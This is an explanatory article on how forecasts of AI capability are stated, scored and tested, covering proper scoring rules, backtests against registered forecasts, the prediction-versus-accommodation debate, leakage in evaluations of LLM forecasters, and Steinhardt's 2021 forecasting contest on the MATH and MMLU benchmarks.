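# Testing forecasts of AI capability: fits to past trends against scored forecasts

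## How AI forecasts are stated, scored and compared

Forecasts of AI capability are claims about what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, such as answering a given share of the questions in a mathematics exam or finishing a programming job that takes a skilled person a day. Governments, companies and researchers rely on them to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Many forecasts extend a curve fitted to AI systems' past results, but a curve can fit every past result closely and still miss the next one. A harder test is to record a forecast before anyone knows the result, then score it. Contest organisers, expert panels and individual authors have recorded predictions about AI progress in this way since 2021, and many of the outcomes are now known.

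### Benchmarks and forecasting questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI models. The state-of-the-art score is the best result any AI system has achieved on a benchmark by a given date, so it gives little information about how a typical system performs.

The example from here on is an invented benchmark of 1,000 mathematics problems, scored by the percentage that a system answers correctly. The state-of-the-art score was 20% at the end of 2021, 30% at the end of 2022, 40% at the end of 2023 and 50% at the end of 2024. In January 2025, people want to forecast the state-of-the-art score at the end of that year.

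A usable forecasting question specifies a quantity, a date, a rule for deciding the answer and a source that settles it. A first attempt for a benchmark might ask for the highest percentage on its public leaderboard on 31 December 2025. People could still dispute the answer if, for example, one system may run computer code and another may not, or a company announces a score that the benchmark's maintainers never confirm. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, written for an online platform where anyone can forecast, advise question writers to define every term, settle such edge cases in advance and name a fallback in case the source stops publishing. They also recommend a test, which they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock: could a genuine clairvoyant say definitively whether the event happened? "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails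 this test because there is no agreed way to tell such a goal from one the creators supplied.

A question's resolution is the official decision on its outcome, and it can differ from what actually happened. The Effective Altruism Forum post *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the question resolved "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense and none came. People who forecast such a question are, strictly speaking, forecasting what the source will report. Metaculus discourages any change to a question once it has opened, because a change could alter the meaning of forecasts that people have already submitted.

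### From a fitted line to a registered forecast

Retrodictive fit is how closely a curve or model matches results that were already known when someone built it. A straight line that rises ten points a year fits the invented benchmark perfectly, passing through all four past scores, but whoever drew the line had already seen those scores.

In a backtest, the designer gives a method only the data up to some past date, then checks its forecasts against later data that she could already see. With the 2024 score hidden, the line through the other three points correctly gives 50% for 2024. The weakness is that she already knew the score, so if the line had missed, she could have tried other curves until one matched.

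When AI systems are backtested as forecasters, it is also difficult to keep the answers out of the material they read. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve large language models (AI systems that produce text) on 464 Metaculus questions about events in the second half of 2024, after the stated end of the models' training data. For 334 questions, Lu collected news articles afterwards and filtered them by publication date. For the other 130, Lu collected the articles on the day each question opened, so that later edits could not reveal the outcome. The scores on the two sets did not differ significantly. Both are still backtests, because the events were over when the systems made their forecasts. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cautions against relying even on the stated end dates of training data, because they are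 usually estimates and later rounds of training may add later knowledge. Its benchmark therefore contains only questions that have no known answer when a forecaster submits.

An out-of-sample forecast predicts results that played no part in building or choosing the method. For the invented benchmark, the line's value of 60% for the end of 2025 is an out-of-sample forecast. It becomes a registered forecast once its author records it publicly, with a date and resolution rules, before the outcome is known. Publication matters because an author can quietly drop a private forecast that goes wrong, leaving readers to see only the successes.

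None of these terms describes the reasoning behind a number. "Ten points a year" is a descriptive extrapolation, which extends a past trend without identifying its cause. Lu also made one, plotting the AI models' scores against their release dates and estimating by "naive extrapolation" that they would match the best human forecasters on such questions before May 2027. A predictive model is an account of what causes progress, so it can forecast a departure from the past trend. Suppose an analyst thinks that each doubling of the computing power used in training adds five points to the invented benchmark, and that developers have been doubling it twice a year. While progress stays steady, her model and the trend line both forecast ten points a year, so their forecasts are indistinguishable. But if chip orders suggest four doublings in 2025, she forecasts 70%, while the trend line gives 60%.

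The word "model" can mean an AI system, such as a chatbot, or an equation fitted to data. Below, "AI model" means the system, "statistical model" means the equation, and "predictive model" keeps the causal sense just given. An AI model can also be a forecaster, as in Lu's study.

### Scores that reward honesty

Most careful forecasts are probabilities, so one outcome rarely proves a forecaster right or wrong. A scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number.

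A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true probabilities, and strictly proper if any other answer gives a worse expected score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the roll of a fair die to show why the obvious rule, scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, is not proper. The chance of a six is about 17%. A forecaster who says so scores 0.72 on average, but one who says 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The share of correct yes-or-no calls is a proper score but not a strictly proper one, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes, because it depends only on which side of 50% each forecast falls. If an event happens, forecasts of 2% and 40% get the same mark.

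Three strictly proper scoring rules recur in work on AI forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write them as penalties, so lower scores are better. Let p be the probability a forecaster states for an event, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

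The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is for forecasts of a quantity. The forecaster states a whole distribution, F(x) is the probability it gives to a result of x or less, and y is now the actual value:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 for every threshold x at or above the actual value and 0 below it.

The Brier score is proper because a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is q and states p, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on p, while (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. For the logarithmic score, the avoidable part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is also zero only when p = q. The CRPS is proper because,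 as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, it is the Brier score of the yes-or-no forecast "the result will be at or below x", added up over every possible x. Stating her true beliefs minimizes the expected penalty at each x, and therefore the total.

Sources report scores differently. Metaculus reverses the sign of logarithmic scores, so higher is better. Some authors add up the Brier score over both the "yes" and "no" answers, which doubles every score.

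### A worked example

Two forecasters estimate the probability that the invented benchmark's state-of-the-art score will reach 75% by the end of 2025. Forecaster A says 2% and forecaster B says 9%. The score is 76% at the end of the year, so the event occurs.

| | A (2%) | B (9%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, event happens | 0.960 | 0.828 | 0.132 |
| Logarithmic score, event happens | 3.91 | 2.41 | 1.50 |
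| Brier score, had it not happened | 0.0004 | 0.0081 | 0.0077 |
| Logarithmic score, had it not happened | 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.074 |

A gave the event a probability of 2% and B gave it 9%, so both scored badly when it happened. A's Brier score is 16% worse than B's, while its logarithmic score is 62% worse. The gap between the logarithmic scores depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. B's probability was 4.5 times A's, so the gap is ln 4.5, or 1.50, and forecasts of 0.2% and 0.9% would have produced the same gap. The Brier score depends on the distance from certainty, which is almost the same for 2% and 9%. With forecasts of 0.2% and 0.9%, the Brier gap would have shrunk from 0.132 to 0.014.

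The Brier penalty also never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. In an example from Metaculus, moving a forecast from 99% to 99.9% raises the logarithmic score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. The platform accepts only forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%, because a single mistaken 0% would otherwise permanently ruin a forecaster's record. The choice of rule therefore matters most where forecasters gave a very low probability to something that then happened.

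Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different proper scores will rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose that each event in a long run has a true probability of 5%, and that forecaster A always gives 2% while forecaster B always gives 9%. The Brier score favours A, who is off by three percentage points where B is off by four. The logarithmic score favours B, because A understates the probability by a factor of 2.5 while B overstates it by a factor of less than two. Both rankings are valid, because the two scores penalise underestimating a rare event differently.

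The same two people can also forecast the score itself. Both centre a bell-shaped distribution on the trend line's 60%. A's standard deviation is 7.3 points, which gives a 2% chance of reaching 75%, and B's is 11.2 points, which gives a 9% chance. The actual score is 76%, so A's CRPS is 11.95 percentage points and B's is 10.45. For a forecast of a single number with no spread, the CRPS is the size of the miss, here 16 points. Unlike the logarithmic score, the CRPS gives credit for probability placed near the outcome as well as on it.

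### Calibration, coverage and the median

A score blends several qualities, and two of them deserve a separate look. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which B gives 9%, about 9 in 100 should occur. Coverage applies the same idea to ranges: it is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. A's central 90% interval runs from 48% to 72% and misses the outcome, while B's runs from 42% to 78% and contains it. Over many such questions, a forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the truth nine times in ten. (Metaculus uses "coverage" for something else, the share of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had a prediction standing.)

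Neither measure is enough by itself. A forecaster who always answers "between 0% and 100%" achieves full coverage but provides no information. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the aim of forecasting as maximizing sharpness, or how concentrated the stated distribution is, while keeping the forecast calibrated.

Both measures also need many questions. Out of 50 independent events, about one should occur if the correct forecast for each is 2%, and four or five if it is 9%. Chance can easily account for that difference. Lu cites an estimate that in a 50-question contest, a forecaster whose probabilities contain a lot of random noise would still beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

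Many of the records come from forecasting tournaments, in which many people forecast the same questions and organisers score them on the outcomes. Organisers usually summarise a group by its median, the middle value when the forecasts are ranked. If five people give 2%, 5%, 9%, 12% and 60%, the median is 9%, while the one outlier raises the mean to almost 18%. Metaculus builds its crowd forecast from a median that gives recent predictions more weight, and reports that this beats most of the individual forecasters because it is less noisy and less biased. Karger and colleagues also take the median of their superforecasters, generalist forecasters selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. A median cancels errors that point in different directions, but it does not correct a mistaken assumption that the whole group shares.

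### Why a score needs a baseline

An average Brier score, where lower is better, depends on how predictable the events are as well as on the forecaster's skill. If every question is about an event that happens 5% of the time, someone who knows only that rate and answers 5% each time will average just under 0.05. On questions as unpredictable as a coin toss, even the best possible forecaster averages 0.25, the same as anyone who answers 50% to everything. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists, notes that weather forecasts may be more accurate simply because the weather was easier to forecast, as with clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

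Comparing scores from different lists of questions can mislead. In Lu's test the best AI model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135. Earlier researchers had reported 0.149 for one human crowd and 0.121 for another group of human forecasters, so o3 seems to have done better than the first group and worse than the second. Lu cautions against comparing these scores directly, since each study used its own questions. Even on a shared list, a forecaster can get a better score by skipping the hard questions. Karger and colleagues therefore require each AI model to forecast every question, and fill any gap with a default answer.

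The usual remedy is a baseline forecast, a mechanical forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues", which anyone could make without expertise. Let S be a forecaster's average penalty and S_ref the baseline's penalty on the same questions. Then

skill score = 1 − S / S_ref

A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 1, one who only matches the mechanical baseline scores 0, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

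A forecast's skill depends on the baseline it is compared with. For the invented benchmark, the "no change" baseline predicts 50%, which missed by 26 points, and the "trend continues" baseline predicts 60%, which missed by 16. Against "no change", A has a skill of 0.54 and B of 0.60. Against the trend, these fall to 0.25 and 0.35. Where scores have been climbing for years, "no change" is easy to beat. The bare trend line is also a little easy to beat, because it states no uncertainty and is therefore penalised for its whole miss. B's forecast is in effect the trend line with a wide margin of error, and against that baseline A's skill is −0.14.

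Skill scores are also generally improper even if the underlying score is proper, as Gneiting and Raftery point out, so a forecaster rewarded by skill score could gain by reporting probabilities they don't believe. For the Brier score, this gain fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. Organisers can avoid the problem by rewarding forecasters on the underlying score and reporting skill scores afterwards.

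### Questions that share a cause

It matters a great deal whether forecasting questions are independent. Karger and colleagues give the example that whether the US stock market reaches a record high is probably unrelated to whether Spain wins the next men's World Cup, but closely related to whether the United States enters a recession. Questions about AI progress tend to be related, like those about the stock market and a recession. A single new training method can raise scores on mathematics, programming and science benchmarks together, and a forecaster who did not expect it will then miss on all of them for the same reason.

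Adding up logarithmic scores ignores any dependence between questions. It is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities a forecaster gave to each outcome, and *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that this product equals the probability of the whole set only if the events are statistically independent. Suppose A gives 2% and B gives 9% to each of five benchmark surprises, and all five occur. If the events were independent, B gave the full set about 1,845 (4.5⁵) times the probability A did, which is overwhelming evidence in B's favour. If one breakthrough caused all five, the true ratio is 4.5, the same as for a single question.

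Most real cases lie in between. When n questions have scores with an average correlation of r, their average is about as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. Twenty questions with an average correlation of 0.5 therefore give about as precise an average as two independent ones. Metaculus partly corrects for this in its tournaments by changing the weight of questions that it judges highly correlated with others. But Metaculus, like anyone else with only one year's outcomes, can seldom know r.

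## Why fitting past results is a different test from forecasting new ones

In the example of the invented mathematics benchmark, the forecaster chose a straight line because it suited the four past scores, then set its slope to match them. She did nothing dishonest. Anyone who extends a trend in AI results makes similar choices, and each choice can build known results into the method.

### How a method absorbs known results

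Free parameters are the numbers in a formula that an analyst adjusts until the curve matches the data. A straight line has two, its level and its slope. A cubic curve has four, so some cubic passes exactly through any four scores. Suppose each of the last three scores on the invented benchmark is off by half a percentage point, or five problems out of 1,000. If the recorded scores are 20%, 30.5%, 39.5% and 50.5%, the cubic through them gives 67% for 2025. If the errors are reversed, giving scores of 20%, 29.5%, 40.5% and 49.5%, the cubic gives 53%. The best-fitting straight line gives 60.25% in the first case and 59.75% in the second.

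The cubic fits both records perfectly and forecasts badly from both, because it has matched the accidental errors along with the trend. Statisticians call this overfitting. One standard guard is the Akaike information criterion, which subtracts the number of free parameters, k, from a measure of fit:

AIC score = ln Pr(data | best-fitting curve) − k

An extra parameter improves this score only if it raises the logarithm of the probability by more than 1. But k counts only the parameters in the formula the analyst reports, so if she tried six formulas and published one with three parameters, k is still 3.

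A forecast also depends on which years of data are used to fit the trend. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) report that the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, or nearly 13% a year, but by only about 10% a year since 1980. Both windows are defensible, but over the following 20 years the long one implies a 15-fold fall in price and the short one an eightfold fall. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Inoue and Rossi warn that researchers who repeat a test with different windows may pick the one that happens to work.

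Researchers can search across benchmarks and predictors in the same way. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, define data mining as trying several forecasting models and reporting only the one that predicts best. If an analyst tests 20 unrelated, useless predictors and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The same thing can happen without anyone intending it, when several researchers each try one predictor and journals publish the one that worked.

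*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) shows that fixing choices in advance limits the room to adjust an analysis after seeing the results, but that it is hard to fix them all. Zhu studied AI models' scores on twelve benchmarks and set four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. One hypothesis required that adjusting for the models' release dates cut the share of variation due to a single general factor by at least 15 percentage points. The cut was 14.9 points, and Zhu reports the failed tests as failures. But the plan did not specify which statistical method to use when testing whether several factors predict a hidden benchmark better than one general index. Several factors predicted better with linear methods, which fitted best, while the single index predicted better with methods that use decision trees.

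### An exponential and a logistic curve

Even an analyst who makes every choice honestly may have data that cannot tell two curves apart. An exponential curve grows by the same percentage in each period, without limit. A logistic curve starts out almost the same, then bends and levels off at a ceiling. If E is the exponential and L is the ceiling, the logistic curve that matches its early part is

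logistic = E / (1 + E/L)

When the logistic has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, the exponential is 1/(1 − f) times as high.

| Logistic, as a share of its ceiling | Exponential, as a share of the same ceiling | Exponential divided by logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 900% | 10 |

The exponential and logistic curves differ by 11% when the logistic is at 10% of its ceiling, and tenfold when it reaches 90%. The exponential doubles a little over six times in between, so if it doubles every year, a forecaster who chose the wrong curve at the 10% point could be off by a factor of ten about six years later.

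An analyst would see a gap smaller than 11%, because she has to estimate the exponential's growth rate from the data. Suppose the true curve is logistic and she takes five measurements, one per doubling, with the last at 10% of the ceiling. The best-fitting exponential comes within 2% of all five, so an error of a few per cent in each measurement would hide the difference.

Early data do not determine the ceiling either. A logistic curve with twice the ceiling and the same early growth is only 5% higher when the original is at 10% of its ceiling, but 82% higher when the original is at 90%. A test scored in percentages has a known maximum of 100%, but METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete have no known maximum.

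### Four tests and what each one lets through

In an in-sample fit, the analyst holds back no data, so the known results can influence every choice described above. The errors that remain after fitting are also a poor guide to the errors in future forecasts. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which error margins calculated from fitting errors were too narrow.

In cross-validation, the analyst hides part of the data, fits the method to the rest, predicts the hidden part, and repeats this until she has hidden every part once. This catches much overfitting, since a curve that has matched random errors tends to miss the hidden points. But when she hides the 2023 score, she still has the scores from 2022 and 2024, so she is filling a gap rather than forecasting. The exponential and logistic curves would both pass this test if all the data came from below 10% of the ceiling. Zhu hid one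 whole benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The same AI models produced all twelve sets of scores, so success shows that the benchmarks are related but is little evidence that the method can forecast the scores of next year's models.

A backtest fits a forecasting method to earlier results and tests it on later ones, but the designer's knowledge of the later results can still influence the choice of method. Inoue and Kilian therefore argue that a backtest protects no better against data mining than an in-sample test does. Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest before publishing forecasts of AI benchmark scores.

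Forecasters can't fit a registered forecast to the outcome, because nobody knows the outcome yet. But if 100 people register forecasts and the best is picked out afterwards, it may just have been lucky. Contests can also encourage gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning, rather than the chance that each answer was right. When many questions depend on one event with even odds, such as a close election, a forecaster can answer as if one result were certain and come top half the time.

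### Does it matter when the evidence arrived?

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether correctly predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodation does, which means building the theory to fit known results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell held that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, while Mill thought such predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar".

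Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defends the value of prediction with a coin-tossing example. One person watches 99 tosses, reads the results back and adds that the 100th will be heads. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance, gets the first 99 right and has also predicted heads for the last. Both people now assert the same sequence, which matches the 99 tosses so far. Yet people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the 100th toss at about one half in the first case and near one in the second. A guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method, while reading back known results is no evidence of one.

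Maher finds the same reasoning in chemistry. Dmitri Mendeleyev's periodic table of 1871 arranged 62 known elements and predicted three undiscovered ones. After chemists found the first of the three, their confidence in the other two rose sharply. Evidence that Mendeleyev's method worked can explain this rise, since adding one element to 62 can hardly account for it.

Critics reply that timing matters only as a sign of something else. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has other grounds for it, and that those grounds provide the extra support. Marc Lange altered Maher's example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Whether someone predicted them then hardly matters, because anyone can see the pattern that the 100th toss should continue.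 In Colin Howson's example of successful accommodation, someone repeatedly draws tickets from an urn, notes the share that are black, and proposes that about the same share of all the tickets in the urn are black. The draws strongly support this hypothesis even though it was chosen to fit them.

John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), also denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself. On his account, data that set a free parameter support the finished theory only if something else already supports the theory's general form. Howson's urn meets that condition, since nobody disputes how random draws behave. The invented benchmark's four scores fix the slope at ten points a year if progress is linear, but they give little reason to think it will stay linear, so the benchmark does not meet the condition. Disagreements about AI forecasts are usually about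 the shape of the curve.

In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit known data, is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same data: Penny builds her theory from the first part and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie builds hers from all of it. Who predicted what makes no difference to a reader who can see both theories and compute their Akaike scores. For a reader who can't, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. Readers of a published AI trend generally can't make that comparison, because they see one curve and none of the discarded ones, so a dated forecast gives them evidence about overfitting that they can't get from the curve.

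### The case for using all the data

Some econometricians think researchers are too quick to hold back data for testing. Many of their colleagues distrust a relationship that appears in the full record but disappears in a backtest. Inoue and Kilian argue that the backtest may be wrong, because splitting the record discards information and makes the test more likely to miss a real relationship. The loss can be large. With independent errors, the uncertainty in a fitted slope is roughly proportional to the number of observations to the power −3/2, so half the record gives a slope nearly three times as uncertain.

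Inoue and Kilian also show that full-sample tests and backtests raise false alarms equally often if the researcher sets the significance threshold to allow for any search among models. In the published version (2005), they add that data mining is not a plausible explanation for why full-sample tests find predictability more often. Diebold, in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), complains that researchers use the Diebold–Mariano test to compare models in simulated forecasting exercises. He helped design the test to compare forecasts, and he writes that simpler and more compelling full-sample procedures exist for comparing models. Peter Hansen and Allan Timmermann prove in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* (2015) that backtest comparisons of regression models are equivalent to a conventional test of the models' parameters.

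One reply is that Inoue and Kilian's proofs require predictors whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, a condition they acknowledge excludes some important cases. Giacomini and White (2006) designed the out-of-sample tests in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* for what they call the realistic situation, in which the forecasting model may have the wrong functional form or leave out relevant dynamics. Anyone choosing between an exponential and a logistic curve is in that situation. Correcting a significance threshold also requires knowing how many models people tried, which readers rarely know.

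The two sides are partly answering different questions. Inoue and Kilian ask whether a predictive relationship exists, and they note that a misspecified model can still be the better choice for forecasting. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, criticises the common assumption that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. Inoue and Kilian's case for using the full sample is strong advice for an analyst building a forecast from scarce data. It counts against backtests, which hold back some of the data, but not against registered forecasts, which are tested on data that did not exist when the forecast was made.

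### What past technologies show about forecast errors

The most developed work on testing trend forecasts concerns the cost of technologies, where researchers call backtesting "hindcasting". Farmer and Lafond report that Nagy and colleagues (2013) used it to compare several formulas and found that two performed best, about equally well. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The other was Wright's law, in which cost depends on how much the industry has produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) later examined forecasts based on Wright's law.

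Farmer and Lafond set out to learn how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. The forecast therefore starts from the latest cost, where an ordinary trend line would start from its own fitted value. If the analyst estimates the average change from m past yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated yearly variance, is

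(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated rate, which compounds every year. The fraction in front is there because the analyst must also estimate the size of the shocks.

Farmer and Lafond mostly used m = 5 because many of their records are short. The typical error is then about 1.5 times the yearly noise at one year, 4.5 times at five years, 7.7 times at ten and 14 times at twenty. For transistors, whose yearly noise was 0.24 in logarithms, a typical forecast would miss by a factor of about 1.5 after one year and more than 6 after ten. Estimating from the whole 38-year record would reduce the ten-year error to a factor of about 2.4.

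Farmer and Lafond compared the theory with 6,391 hindcasts, covering 53 technologies and horizons of up to 20 years. They had to make one adjustment to the formula, because shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction, which makes long-range errors larger. After the adjustment, errors for very different technologies and horizons followed roughly the same distribution. This let them state probabilities, such as a 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Expert forecasts offer less guidance. For example, Farmer and Lafond cite estimates of US nuclear power costs that were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

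The study has the weaknesses of a backtest. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the full record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. They report that removing data in various ways did not change the basic results. However, they added the adjustment for correlation between neighbouring years after seeing that correlation in the data. The 6,391 hindcasts also overlap heavily, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

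AI benchmarks are harder to forecast. Technologies that improved faster also had noisier progress, and in a linear fit the rate of improvement explained 87% of the variation in noise. Benchmark records are also often short. The invented benchmark's four scores give only three yearly changes (m = 3), which is too few for the formula to give a finite expected error.

### Leaks in backtests of AI forecasters

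When the forecaster is an AI model, the answers can leak to it directly. Lu reduced one such leak by collecting news on the day each question opened. Paleka and colleagues describe several others and show that some appear in published tests.

Testing forecasters only on questions whose answers are already known can reveal some of those answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a researcher in 2025 includes the question because its answer is now known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if it was "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one published question set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of another was trivial to forecast for a similar reason.

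Questions about AI progress are just as prone to this bias. If a researcher in January 2026 gathers every resolved question of the form "Will this benchmark's top score reach a given level before 2030?", all of them will have resolved "yes", because a "no" can't be confirmed until 2030. The forecaster who gave the highest probabilities will then appear to be the most accurate. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

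Writing questions from news reports after the events creates a different bias, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what did not. On one such set of yes-or-no questions, even weak classifiers got more than 80% right by using shortcuts in the questions. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. They admit that this judgement is subjective.

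Search engines leak later information in ways that are harder to filter. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, restricted to January–September 2024, returned a page dated January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because the engine ranks them using what people came to care about afterward. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

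OpenAI's GPT-4o may illustrate Karger and colleagues' warning about the stated end dates of training data. It gave October 2023 as its cut-off, but when Paleka and colleagues told it the cut-off was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023. They could not confirm that its training data ran past October, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit that month and the model might have guessed the date. They suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cut-off, or counting from the model's release date.

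An AI model may also find human forecasts of the same question and copy them, so a claim that it "matches" human forecasters can be circular. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose giving the system access to the crowd's past forecasts and measuring how much it improves on them. They do not claim to have shown that any published result would fall once researchers closed these leaks. Some leaks might help every system equally and leave the rankings unchanged, but systems can exploit them to different degrees, and readers cannot tell from a backtest score how much of it came from forecasting.

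## The contest on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, 2021 to 2023

A contest that opened in August 2021 avoided the leaks that affect backtests, because nobody yet knew the answers. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of what the state-of-the-art score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that typically pays people under a proper scoring rule. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four dates.

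Two of the benchmarks were for language models. MATH, which Steinhardt had helped to create, is a set of competition problems for high-school students, and a system must produce the answer itself. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. The other two benchmarks tested vision. In Something Something v2, systems must recognise what happens in video clips, and in the robust-accuracy version of CIFAR-10, they must classify small images deliberately altered to cause mistakes.

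The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimates were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 estimate was surprisingly high. He expected the benchmark to stay hard for some years, and wrote that he would be impressed by a system that solved more than half the problems.

### The first results

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
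|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) described progress on MATH as "much faster than predicted". The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far upper tails of the forecast distributions. The two vision results were towards the edges of their distributions, but the forecasters had given those regions some real probability.

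CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties such as robustness lagged behind. But a single shortfall of 3.8 points, within the forecasters' own interval, is weak evidence for that.

Two misses out of four is poor coverage for 90% intervals. If the benchmarks were independent and the forecasters well calibrated, they would miss at least twice only about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models, and if the forecasts for those two always missed together, the chance would be about 11%. The number of misses is therefore less informative than the size of the miss on MATH, where the forecasters were 38 points too low.

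The forecasters did hardly better than a baseline of "no change", which would have missed by 43 points on MATH. On MMLU, where the best earlier score in Steinhardt's records was 53.9%, the baseline would have missed by 13.6 points, and the forecasters missed by 10.4.

### Whether the contest's design explains the misses

The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Google had trained it further on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics. It published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved, and Steinhardt was told this was a coincidence. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had resolved one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high.

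The first year's score on MATH therefore depended heavily on luck, since moving the deadline by a day changes which question the forecasters got wrong. With either deadline, they expected a score of about 50% three years too late. Minerva had already passed their estimates for 2023 and 2024, and had almost reached the one for 2025.

Hypermind's interface may also have contributed to the errors. It limited the standard deviation of some forecasts, so very unsure forecasters could not express their full uncertainty. Eli Lifland, who took part in the contest, had complained about the limit in his notes on MMLU. He later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result if he could have entered any distribution. On MATH, he had not used the full width the interface allowed, and he thought it 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile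 even without the limit.

The forecasters may also have lacked motivation or skill. Steinhardt divided each prize pool by the 60 to 70 participants and estimated that each participant would get an average of about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per date. Hypermind's regulars were more used to questions about geopolitics.

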